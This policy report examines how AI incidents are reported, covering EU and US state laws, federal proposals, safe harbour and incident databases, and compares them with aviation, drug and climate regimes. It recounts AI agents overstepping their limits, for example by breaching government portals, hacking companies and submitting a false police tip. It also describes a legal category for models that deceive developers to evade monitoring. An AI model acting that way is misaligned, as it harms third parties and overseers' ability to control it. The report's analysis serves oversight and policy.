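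Both halves of that calculation are uncertain, because some patients never finish the packet and doctors don't report most side effects. When Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006, they found a median under-reporting rate of 94%. The rate of reports could fall simply because doctors had lost interest in an older drug. Some patients would have had liver injuries without the drug, so companies often compare the number of cases with the number they would expect in similar people who don't take it. They present figures from clinical trials separately, because in trials they know exactly who received the drug.

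The EU schedule works because the drug stays the same while doctors learn more about it. Frontier AI changes so quickly that reports on the same schedule might never become less frequent than every six months.

### Climate: confidence, likelihood and government approval

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a UN body whose members are governments, asks scientists to assess the published research on climate change. The scientists use one scale for how probable something is and another for how confident they are in a finding. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, and "virtually certain" at least 99%. Confidence runs from very low to very high, and depends on how much evidence there is, how good it is, and whether it agrees.

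For example, if you have tossed a coin a thousand times and got about 500 heads, you can say with high confidence that the chance of heads is 50%. If a stranger hands you a bent coin, you might still say 50%, but with low confidence.

In 2021, the IPCC estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would very likely warm the planet by between 2°C and 5°C eventually, with high confidence in the lower limit but only medium confidence in the upper one. A city planning its flood defences can therefore see that scientists have ruled out a small rise more firmly than a very large one. A report on frontier AI might similarly say that an agent was likely to leave its test environment under certain conditions, but with low confidence because a single company had run all the tests.

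Readers can still misunderstand the IPCC's words for probability. In a 2009 study, David Budescu and colleagues gave people sentences from IPCC reports. Many took "very likely" to mean a probability well below 90%, even when they had the official definitions. Printing the numbers next to the words helped.

Governments approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line. Delegates discuss each sentence until nobody objects, while the scientists check that the wording still fits the full report. The delegates accept the full report as a whole.

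Approving the summaries of IPCC reports makes it harder for governments to dispute the findings later. At the UN climate conference in 2023, countries with very different interests adopted a decision that repeated the IPCC's figure of a 43% cut in greenhouse gas emissions by 2030 to limit warming to 1.5°C. But approval doesn't guarantee support. In 2018, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let a UN climate conference "welcome" an IPCC report whose summary governments had approved two months earlier.

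Approval also takes time. The scientists writing the IPCC's 2021 report on climate science stopped accepting new research at the end of January. The report came out in August, almost eight years after the previous one on the subject. In 2022, delegates took a weekend longer than scheduled to approve the summary on how to cut emissions.

Governments can also remove useful information during line-by-line approval. At a 2014 meeting in Berlin, they removed figures showing emissions by country income group from the summary, because some feared that others would use the groups against them in climate negotiations. The figures stayed in the full report, which far fewer people read. Line-by-line approval would probably cause more problems for reports on frontier AI. A government might object to a sentence about a company based in its country, and the model being described could be out of date before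 delegates agreed on the wording.

### Aviation: near misses and protection from punishment

On 1 December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, and all 92 people on board died. The pilots had misunderstood an air traffic controller's instruction and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. They told their company, which warned its own pilots, but other airlines didn't hear about it.

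The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a national reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which doesn't regulate pilots, took over the reports the following year and called the programme the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA an account of what went wrong. Analysts read it and may call the reporter with questions. They then remove names and other identifying details, and send the reporter back the part of the form that has their name. NASA can warn the FAA or an airline about an urgent danger, and adds many of the reports to a public database.

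The FAA promises not to use these reports to punish people, except those about accidents or crimes. It also waives the penalty for a violation that it discovers in some other way, if the person sent NASA a report within ten days. The waiver applies only if the violation was unintentional and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and if the FAA had not found the person in violation during the previous five years.

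Suppose a pilot mistakenly descends to 5,000 feet when she should have stayed at 6,000, and reports it to NASA three days later. The FAA sees the mistake on radar and finds that she broke the rules, but doesn't suspend her licence because she reported it. If she had flown low on purpose, the report wouldn't have protected her from suspension.

The protection encourages people to report, but it also affects what they report. Pilots have more reason to tell NASA about mistakes that radar will reveal than about mistakes nobody else could discover. The number of reports also rises when there are more flights, or when a pilots' union reminds its members about the ten-day limit, so it does not measure how often pilots make mistakes. The reports can still be useful. If forty pilots say they misread the same airport chart, the publisher should look at the chart, even though nobody knows how many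 other pilots misread it.

### What Wei and Heim found in nine industries

Wei and Heim compared American reporting systems for nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They use seven dimensions to describe the design of any such system, and this table applies them to NASA's system.

| Dimension | Options | NASA's system |
|---|---|---|
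| Policy goal | Safety learning or accountability | Safety learning |
| Who sends and receives reports | Users, victims, employees, companies, other outsiders, government | Mainly aviation workers, reporting to an agency that doesn't regulate them |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm | Mainly hazards and near misses |
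| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential |
| What happens afterwards | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Sharing and public disclosure |

A "situation" here is a hazard in conditions where it could do harm, such as a faulty safeguard in a product that people have started using.

A reporting system's goal affects most other choices about its design. Systems meant to hold companies to account are usually mandatory and run by regulators, and they mostly cover serious harm, which leaves out a lot of information. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, fewer than 1% of reported incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. Wei and Heim recommend combining mandatory reports with voluntary ones, so that people can also learn from near misses.

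Mandatory reporting systems need precise definitions, because companies exploit vague ones. Some US states didn't require companies to report data breaches if the stolen data was encrypted, and companies kept quiet even when the thieves had also taken the key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. Car manufacturers have told regulators that a fault was unrelated to safety, and one later recalled cars because of the same fault.

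Reports also have to come from several sources. In a European Commission poll, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer, and only 10% told a government agency. Someone whose AI travel agent books the wrong flight will probably complain to the travel company, which may never tell the developer of the underlying model. But too many separate reporting systems make the data hard to combine, as in American cybersecurity, where 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements between them, some of which overlap.

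The Federal Railroad Administration created a programme similar to NASA's system, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 American railway companies took part. Some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Confidential reporting to a trusted agency was evidently not enough without the industry's support.

Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model suits AI. AI companies compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details that investigators would need. AI can cause harm in any industry that uses it, whereas aviation incidents are confined to one industry. Labour unions help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes, but AI companies have almost no unions. If regulators worked as closely with AI companies as the FAA does with airlines, the companies might also gain too much influence over the regulators.

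These are good reasons for caution, although the study can't show how often reporting systems fail, because Wei and Heim chose industries with well-established systems. They also didn't compare the costs of reporting with its benefits.

### Which conditions does frontier AI lack?

| Feature | Purpose | Condition for success |
|---|---|---|
| Famine phases with numerical thresholds | Compare areas and show where help is most urgent | Agreed measures, and access for the people who take them |
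| Drug safety reports at lengthening intervals | Concentrate on drugs that doctors know least about | A stable product and an estimate of exposure |
| Separate scales for likelihood and confidence | Show how good the evidence for a probability is | Enough independent evidence to compare, and readers who understand the scales |
| Line-by-line approval by governments | Make findings harder to reject later | Governments that will compromise, and a subject that changes slowly |
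| Confidential near-miss reports | Learn from mistakes before they kill people | A recipient that people trust, and an industry willing to take part |

Frontier AI has no severity scale as widely accepted as the IPC's, and a developer can refuse to let outsiders examine its records. AI products also change too quickly for the EU's schedule for drug safety reports or for line-by-line approval of reports.

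The lack of exposure data should be easier to fix. A drug company can't see how many of its tablets patients actually take, but an AI developer that runs a model on its own servers can count the requests and measure how long its agents work. The developer may therefore know more about exposure than a drug company does, and regulators could require it to publish the totals. This wouldn't work for models that people download and run on their own computers, because the developer can't measure that use.

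Confidential reporting would be harder to establish. NIST, the American standards agency, doesn't regulate AI companies, so it could perhaps collect reports as NASA does for aviation. But NASA's promise of confidentiality is valuable to pilots because the FAA has agreed to limit punishment, and AI engineers would need similar protection from their employers as well as from regulators. A later section discusses legal protection for the companies.

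Of these practices, the IPCC's scales require the least cooperation from others. An AI report could adopt them without permission from companies or governments, as long as it printed the probability range beside each likelihood term. It would often have to assign "low confidence" to findings when all the evidence came from one developer.

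## How does news of an AI incident reach the authorities?

Authorities depend largely on developers for news of AI incidents. As of December 2026, laws in the EU and California required developers to report some incidents, and similar laws in New York and Illinois were due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The US federal government had no reporting law specific to AI and was still designing a process.

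### Four laws and their deadlines

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents "without undue delay", a phrase that could be interpreted differently. The law presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A voluntary code of practice adds fixed deadlines. Companies that sign it also promise an update at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

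The three American laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They all define a reportable event, called a "critical safety incident", in the same way.

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights law. The code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Act: without undue delay. Code: 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
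| California, SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services | Exempt from public records requests |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has reason to believe, that one occurred | DIGIT, an office in the Department of Financial Services | Exempt from public disclosure |
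| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe that one occurred | The state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General | Exempt from freedom of information requests |

All three states also require the developer to tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In New York, the developer must still file the 72-hour report, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).

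State laws differ on when the reporting period begins. California's law, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, counts 15 days from "discovering" the incident. Mondaq's guide for company lawyers, *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, lists "discover" among the terms the law leaves undefined. New York's law is clearer. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the 72 hours can start when the developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred, before it is certain. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also counts from reasonable belief.

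Suppose an engineer notices strange log entries on 1 June. By 4 June her team has good reason to believe that an agent escaped its controls and injured someone, and on 20 June the team proves it. A report would be due by 7 June in New York and Illinois. In California the deadline could be 16 June, 19 June or 5 July, depending on which of the three dates counts as the discovery, and the company would have good reason to prefer the latest deadline.

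The reports are short. California asks for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. A developer may amend its report when it learns more, but doesn't have to. These rules largely resolve the Frontier Model Forum's complaint that early deadlines produce unreliable reports, because a developer can write a short and plain statement before it finishes investigating.

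All three states also let members of the public report incidents. However, California requires its officials to review developers' reports and only permits them to review reports from the public. This is a strange priority, because outsiders have uncovered several of the incidents that developers missed.

State officials may pass reports to other parts of government after considering trade secrets and security. People writing a standing report would probably see only anonymised annual summaries, which are due to begin in California in 2027, New York in 2028 and Illinois in 2029. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue that information is much less useful if it stays in a state agency with limited authority. They note that the EU's AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with countries that sign a confidentiality agreement.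 The Commission could therefore warn American officials about an incident, but independent researchers would still need separate permission to see the details.

### What the American definition leaves out

Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm. The first two are unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and loss of control, when either leads to death or injury. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the laws define as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage.

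If someone stole the weights of the world's most capable model, its developer would therefore have no duty under this definition to report the theft until somebody got hurt. Arnold and Llerena reasonably argue that developers should have to report model theft and loss of control even when no harm results.

The remaining category applies only when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It does not require an injury. Arnold and Llerena observe that officials may need a detailed report before they can tell whether the developer had to send one.

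The breach of an Australian government website in June 2026 shows how hard it can be to decide whether an incident must be reported. An OpenAI agent got into non-public files on a portal for health statistics, and no one was injured. To decide whether an American state law applied, a lawyer would need to know whether the agent had deceived OpenAI and whether the breach showed a higher risk of catastrophe. She could argue either point for a long time, so these are poor tests for deciding whether to send a one-page form.

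Arnold and Llerena would instead base the duty to report on whether an event is likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. Such an event might be unexpected, reveal a dangerous capability, or expose a security failure. They want regulators to be able to revise the list, because an event that is surprising in 2026 may be routine in 2028. This would also matter because "unexpected" is vague, and companies in other industries have exploited vague definitions.

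Ortega (2025), in *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats*, suggests a more precise test for what must be reported. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model doesn't pose an unacceptable threat. It would then have to report, within 24 hours of discovery, any event that weakened a claim in that argument. If the developer had claimed that its model would refuse to help anyone attack a power grid, it would have to report even a single conversation in which the model helped, whether or not an attack followed.

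Ortega's proposal would make developers report failures of the safeguards they had relied on, before anyone was hurt. But a developer that made fewer or vaguer claims would have less to report, so someone would have to check the claims first. The proposal also covers only models that the public can already use, while many of the incidents of 2026 happened during training or testing.

### The federal process

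In early August 2026, the White House showed selected AI companies a framework for overseeing the most powerful models. It included no process for public incident reporting, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). The White House planned to keep the document private and didn't let attendees photograph it, so they had to rely on memory.

President Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI policy, on 4 October. Its leaders soon warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Its charter, adopted on 15 October, gave it until 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is responsible for building a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches,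 hacks and jailbreaks (ways of making a model ignore its safeguards).

The task force discussed no new laws or rules at that meeting. Two days later its chair, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said it was considering mandatory reporting, according to the government technology site MeriTalk. He gave the example of Anthropic's agents, which had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. Clayton said the government had immediately told Anthropic to help the affected organisations and prevent it from happening again. The applications arrived over several months, which suggests an earlier warning would have helped the government.

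NIST, the NSA and CISA published their voluntary practices on 16 October. According to a summary by the National Law Review, a legal news site, a developer should notify everyone whose systems its agent compromised, including organisations the agent passed through to reach its target. The developer should share timelines and transcripts with the people dealing with the damage. After making any reports the law requires, it should voluntarily tell specialist centres at NIST and the NSA about control incidents and near misses, including what the agent did without permission and which systems it compromised. It should also inform the public when and where it has to.

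NIST, NSA and CISA also advise developers to set up a channel for reports from affected outsiders. The packaging firm's clerk in the warehouse case could have used one to ask about the orders. The state laws don't require such a channel, and under them the developer's reports go to officials, so the packaging firm might never hear from anyone. It would be sensible to require notice to affected parties.

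At a White House meeting on 12 November, task force officials proposed that federal agencies limit enforcement over cybersecurity incidents for 12 months or longer, to encourage AI companies to report serious ones. A Chinese news report, 金融界's *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026), attributes this account to one unnamed official. The official said the agencies' old criteria for taking action might be outdated and discourage companies from sharing information. The proposal concerned only federal regulators, so it would not by itself have stopped a state prosecutor or a private plaintiff from suing.

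Congress has not passed a reporting law either. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) began as a bipartisan bill in the House. By 1 December, Democrat Lori Trahan was rewriting it to expand incident reporting, but her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version would override only state AI laws that are less strict. Bills lapse when a new Congress meets in January, so Trahan would have to reintroduce hers. Her party will control both chambers, which should improve the bill's chances, although the president could veto it.

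A federal protocol might become binding even without an act of Congress. Each of the three states lets developers meet its reporting duty by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has approved. A developer that chose this route and then ignored the federal guidance would be breaking state law. In California, the federal requirements must be substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter, so the state could decline to approve Michael's system if it turned out to be weaker than the state laws.

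### Three delays

The time between an incident and its publication has three parts: the time taken to detect the incident, then to notify the authorities, and then to publish. Different measures shorten each part, as the Australian case shows.

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal with aggregate data on health spending and drug subsidies. The Australian government said the agent had accessed no personal information. OpenAI identified the breach in August, during a review begun after its agents broke into Hugging Face. It notified the government on 10 September by e-mailing a public mailbox, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September.

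The Philadelphia case also involved a public website. On 18 July, Anthropic asked its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to think up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On a police site about unsolved murders, the model filled in a form indicating that it might have information about one of the cases. The false tip was marked as spam and never reached the police. Anthropic disclosed it on 9 October, according to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), which doesn't include the dates when Anthropic found the tip or told the police.

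| | Medicare portal | Philadelphia tip |
|---|---|---|
| Event to detection | 44 to 74 days | Not given |
| Detection to notification | 10 to 40 days | Not given |
| Notification to publication | 14 days | Not given |
| Total | 98 days | 83 days |

The Medicare figures are ranges because OpenAI did not give the exact day in August when it identified the breach. If it identified the breach on 1 August, it took 44 days to notice and another 40 to tell Australia. If it identified the breach on 31 August, it took 74 days to notice and another 10 to tell Australia. OpenAI would have missed a 72-hour deadline in either case. It would have met a 15-day deadline only if it had identified the breach on or after 26 August.

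Whichever day is right, detection took longer than notification. A 72-hour rule would have saved between 7 and 37 of the 98 days, but it would not have shortened the weeks before anyone at OpenAI noticed the breach. Companies can detect breaches sooner by monitoring agents while they work and keeping good logs. OpenAI had to search 50 petabytes of data in its review, using AI to flag material for people to examine. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, admitted that the company should have been much faster to raise the alarm.

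A deadline that starts at discovery can also give a company a reason not to look for incidents. Arnold and Llerena describe a similar problem with risk assessments. If a company has to report only what an assessment reveals, and the law sets no minimum standard for the assessment, it can avoid reporting by doing a poor assessment. A reporting law therefore needs to require some monitoring.

Sometimes someone other than the developer finds the incident. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI, told the Canadian government on 28 September that AI agents had tried to hack the website of its national library and archives. The attempts, on 28 May and 9 June, had apparently failed. Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, but only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. Rules that set notification deadlines should let outsiders trigger them,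 for example by requiring a developer to answer a credible report within a few days.

E-mailing a public mailbox was a separate mistake. A government may take days to find such a message among complaints and advertisements, even though the sender can claim to have given notice. Governments could fix this cheaply by publishing a contact number that is staffed at all hours, and companies could phone to check that someone has read the message.

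K. Shanmugam, Singapore's coordinating minister for national security, said on 13 October that Singapore and other countries had asked the major AI companies to share details of incidents immediately, so that governments could understand events in real time. Lehane replied two days later that OpenAI would alert affected agencies and organisations in Singapore as soon as it was confident it had identified an incident. He didn't commit to a deadline in hours or days, and said he was waiting to see whether Singapore would set one.

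"Immediately" means little in that promise, because OpenAI decides when it is confident. A company could take a month to become confident and then send its message within the hour. But Lehane fairly pointed out that some governments want a thorough analysis and others want to know at once. Two separate messages could satisfy both. Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies send a simple notice when a full report would get in the way of containing the incident, then a fuller account once they have dealt with it. In the first message, the developer could write "we think our agent entered your server on Tuesday, and we are checking" without knowing why it happened.

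The right delay before publication is harder to judge, but two weeks seems reasonable because an organisation may need time to repair its systems before the weakness is made public. OpenAI lets organisations affected by incidents from its review decide whether to be named, and publishes a general account if they decline. Leaving out names protects victims from embarrassment, but it can prevent researchers from telling whether two accounts describe the same event.

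### Testing GovAI's recommendations

In September 2026, GovAI recommended seven changes to the American state laws and the EU rules:

1. Make developers report near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Make it easier to establish whose agent was responsible.
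5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Test safe harbour arrangements to encourage early and candid reports.
7. Require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do so, and share the lessons across the industry.

The Philadelphia tip is a good test of the first recommendation. It caused no reported harm, because the site marked it as spam and the police never received it. If they had, detectives might have spent time on a false lead in a murder case. Other developers whose models practise on live websites would want to know about the incident. But nobody needed to know within 72 hours, and officials who received urgent messages about every false form would soon stop reading them.

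Developers could instead report near misses in a regular summary and send a separate notice whenever an agent has affected an outside organisation. Arnold and Llerena favour periodic reporting for many events, partly because it costs companies less. California, New York and Illinois already expect large developers to send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, generally every three months. Developers could add a page on near misses to those summaries.

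The second recommendation would probably change less in the United States than it first appears. The state forms already include a question about whether an incident involved internal use, so the laws don't exclude a model simply because it is unreleased. The larger obstacle is that an incident must involve injury, enormous damage or deception to be reportable. If legislators added the word "training" but kept that threshold, most of the incidents of 2026 would still go unreported, so they would have to adopt the first two recommendations together.

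Independent investigation matters most when the developer's account is the only one. Officials reading the four items on California's form would learn that an agent had entered the Medicare portal on 18 June, but not what instructions the agent had, how closely OpenAI was watching it, or whether anyone had seen similar behaviour before. Arnold and Llerena would give agencies the power to investigate such questions after a serious event. Ortega would go further and give investigators access to the AI system itself, as well as to documents and test results. The EU doesn't require an independent investigation, so a developer can meet its reporting duty there without outsiders checking what it says.

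Investigations are slow and need skilled people, so governments should reserve them for a few cases. An outside investigator could reasonably examine a breach of a government's health portal. For twenty incomplete visa forms, asking the developer a few questions might be enough, unless it couldn't explain why the forms were incomplete.

The Canadian case is a reason to make agents easier to trace to their developers. Transluce thought the hacking attempts were consistent with earlier activity by OpenAI's agents, but couldn't confidently link the attempts to the company, so the library couldn't be sure which developer's logs to ask for. If agents carried some reliable sign of their origin, a victim could contact the right developer directly. But an agent that had escaped its limits might hide or lose the sign, so investigators would also need the developer's logs.

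This also makes the fifth recommendation important. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in August only because it had kept the records from June. A company that deleted its logs after 30 days would have found nothing, and could truthfully have told a regulator that it had discovered no incident. Keeping all logs indefinitely would be expensive and could expose users' private information. A fixed retention period for the logs of agents with internet access, perhaps a year, would cover all the delays described here.

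### The case for voluntary sharing

The Frontier Model Forum opposes mandatory reporting of near misses and other lesser events. Part of its reasoning is that broad definitions would produce so many reports that officials would struggle to find the serious ones, while vague definitions would lead companies to report different things. It also argues that a duty to report doesn't give an agency the staff to respond. For example, a state office with five employees couldn't respond adequately to 10,000 messages a month.

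The Forum also argues that information sharing depends on trust. Companies share information to get useful information in return, and they will share less if doing so exposes them to fines, lawsuits or a loss of competitive advantage. For example, an engineer might want to warn a rival company that a safeguard had failed in an unusual way. If that warning automatically required her employer to file a report with the state, its lawyers might tell her not to send it. The Forum therefore wants companies to be able to exchange information without triggering reporting duties.

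The Forum's members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about weaknesses in models, threats from people trying to steal or manipulate them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use the information only for safety and security. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found the details of how companies were using the agreement unclear. After the agreement's first year, the Forum called the results promising and credited it with specific improvements at member companies, but gave no figures.

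The Forum is right that some information is better suited to a conversation between engineers than to a government form. But the first members of its exchange were six AI companies, and the Forum was still exploring how to include governments. A library in Canada or a hospital buying an AI agent learns nothing from the exchange. The Google case also shows why voluntary disclosure isn't enough. The public heard about the hacked companies months later, and only because a newspaper had asked.

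A mandatory summary of near misses wouldn't have to end the private exchange. Legislators could state that a message sent through the exchange doesn't count as a report or start a deadline, but that the underlying event still starts one if it meets the legal definition. The engineer could then warn her rival on Tuesday, and her employer could include the failure in its summary at the end of the quarter.

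### Safe harbour, for and against

A safe harbour limits the legal consequences for a company that reports an incident promptly and candidly. The main argument for it is that when detection is poor, punishment falls most heavily on honest companies. Arnold and Llerena note that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. A company that searches 50 petabytes of data and finds ten incidents will look worse than one that never searched.

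The fines for failing to report are also small. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). New York and Illinois allow $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The laws' stricter duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and $1 million is less than 0.2% of that.

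Suppose a developer finds an incident and believes that reporting it would create a 50% chance of losing a $20 million lawsuit. Reporting would then cost it $10 million on average. If it keeps quiet, it expects a 10% chance that someone will discover the incident, in which case it would certainly lose the lawsuit and also pay a $1 million fine. Silence would cost it only $2.1 million on average. A legislature relying on fines alone would need one above $80 million to make silence cost more than reporting. These numbers are invented, and a company might also care about its reputation or its employees' consciences, but the example shows why a small fine may not produce a candid report.

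They also show a weakness of the November proposal. If federal agencies promised not to fine this developer, its $10 million risk from the lawsuit would remain. The proposal might help a company that mainly feared federal regulators. To reassure one that feared lawsuits, legislators would have to restrict how plaintiffs could use its report, which could hurt people with good claims. A compromise would keep the report itself out of court but let plaintiffs obtain the original logs and question witnesses.

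Opponents of safe harbour can cite Clayton's own statement in October about AI products that hack websites: "If your product does that, you are responsible." If an agent damages a business's server, the business still has to pay for repairs, even if the developer reports the damage quickly. Companies might also take fewer precautions if they knew that a prompt report would protect them. A general limit on enforcement would be especially hard to defend if it protected companies that reported nothing.

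Legislators could meet much of this objection by attaching conditions, as the FAA does when it waives penalties for pilots who report their mistakes. A developer might qualify only if it notified the authorities and the affected organisation within 72 hours, preserved its logs, and had not acted deliberately or recklessly. It would still have to compensate victims. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took at least ten days to tell Australia, so it would not have qualified, but a similar rule might have persuaded it to send the e-mail sooner.

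GovAI sensibly suggests a pilot, since nobody knows how developers would respond. A state could offer them protection from its own fines for two years and record when each one detected and reported an incident. If developers sent more reports but no sooner, the state could tighten the deadline. If they reported only incidents that journalists were already investigating, it could withdraw the protection.

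## What do AI incident databases show, and what can their counts not show?

Officials keep most notifications confidential, so people outside government who want to know how often AI systems cause harm usually start with a public database. These databases, which volunteers, editors and computer programs build mainly from news reports, are useful for finding examples, but their totals are easy to misread.

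### Where the entries come from

Sean McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database (AIID) in 2018 because companies were repeating one another's mistakes, as he explains in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026). The database covers cases where an AI system was allegedly involved in harm or near harm to people, property or the environment. Anyone can submit a report, and human editors decide what to publish. The database had received 5,866 submissions by spring 2026, as Mengesha, Owen and colleagues report in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (2026). Of these, 84% came from 123 named contributors. Some contributors search for incidents, but most submit articles they happen to read, so the database partly reflects what a small group reads.

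The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) is largely automated. A news platform groups articles about the same event, and language models sort the groups into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. The OECD wants AIM to give policymakers an evidence base, which is close to the purpose of a common report.

MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify every incident in the AIID by cause, type of risk and severity. It doesn't collect incidents of its own, so it can't independently confirm a trend found in the AIID.

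The AIID held 1,597 incidents when Chincholikar and Chawla downloaded it on 27 July for *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (2026). AIM was already much larger in the spring.

| Collection | Source of entries | What it counts | Size | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Submissions, mostly news articles | Incidents and near misses, sometimes several in one entry | 1,597 (July 2026) | Human editors |
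| AIM | A news platform | Groups of articles about an event | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards (spring 2026) | Language models |
| MIT tracker | The AIID | The AIID's incidents | Same as the AIID | AIID editors check the incidents; a language model classifies them |

All three databases cover AI in general, not just frontier AI. On 21 September 2026, the home page of the AI Incident Database showed five new entries. Two were about police officers who had used licence-plate readers to track women they knew. The others were about fake sexual images, a medical note-taking program that falsely recorded that a patient used drugs, and a knife attacker who had reportedly used ChatGPT to plan his crime. None involved an AI agent breaching its limits. Anyone writing about frontier AI would first have to pick out the relevant entries.

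In MIT's classification of AI incidents, the share that involved fraud, scams or targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share caused by a lack of capability or robustness fell. The falling share doesn't necessarily mean AI systems made fewer mistakes. If a database had 40 such failures among 100 incidents one year and 60 among 300 the next, their share would halve even though the number of failures rose.

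### One event, many entries

AIM processes four days of articles at a time, so it may list an event again as a new one if a newspaper returns to it a week later. In the invented warehouse case, if a local paper reported the agent's sixty orders in March and a trade magazine covered them in April, AIM could show two hazards where the AIID showed one incident.

Mengesha and colleagues found how large this effect can be when they searched AIM for American cases in which a chatbot had encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm. The number of matching entries rose almost tenfold, from 8 for 2024 to 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

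A single entry in the AIID can cover thousands of events. The same search found 2 AIID entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but the estimated number of harmful conversations they covered rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all of that increase came from two entries. One was based on an OpenAI statement about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other on a survey of chatbot characters designed to promote various harms.

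Researchers who combine databases have to merge the duplicates themselves. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, combined the AIID, AIM and a third collection, AIAAIC. They dropped AIM entries in which no harm had occurred and merged records of the same event. This left 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026, fewer than AIM alone had listed in the spring.

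Duplicates are common even in a small specialised catalogue. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) describes a search for AI agent failures in 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, company disclosures and court records. The search found 602 candidates, of which 115, nearly one in five, were duplicates. A curator reviewed every proposed merger and recorded the decision, so other people can check the final figure of 487. The registry also includes vulnerabilities, so that figure doesn't show how many times agents have done harm.

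*RiskNet* (2026), which describes a dataset drawn from news reports, recommends merging articles about the same incident and counting incidents instead of articles, but warns that software may still split one event into several. Anyone who publishes a total should therefore also publish the rules for deciding when two reports describe the same event.

### What never reaches a database

Duplicates make totals too high, while missing events make them too low. Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages an event has to pass before it is counted. Someone must notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, make a record, and pass the record to somebody who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition. The losses compound, so if 70% of events got through each stage, only about 12% would reach the database.

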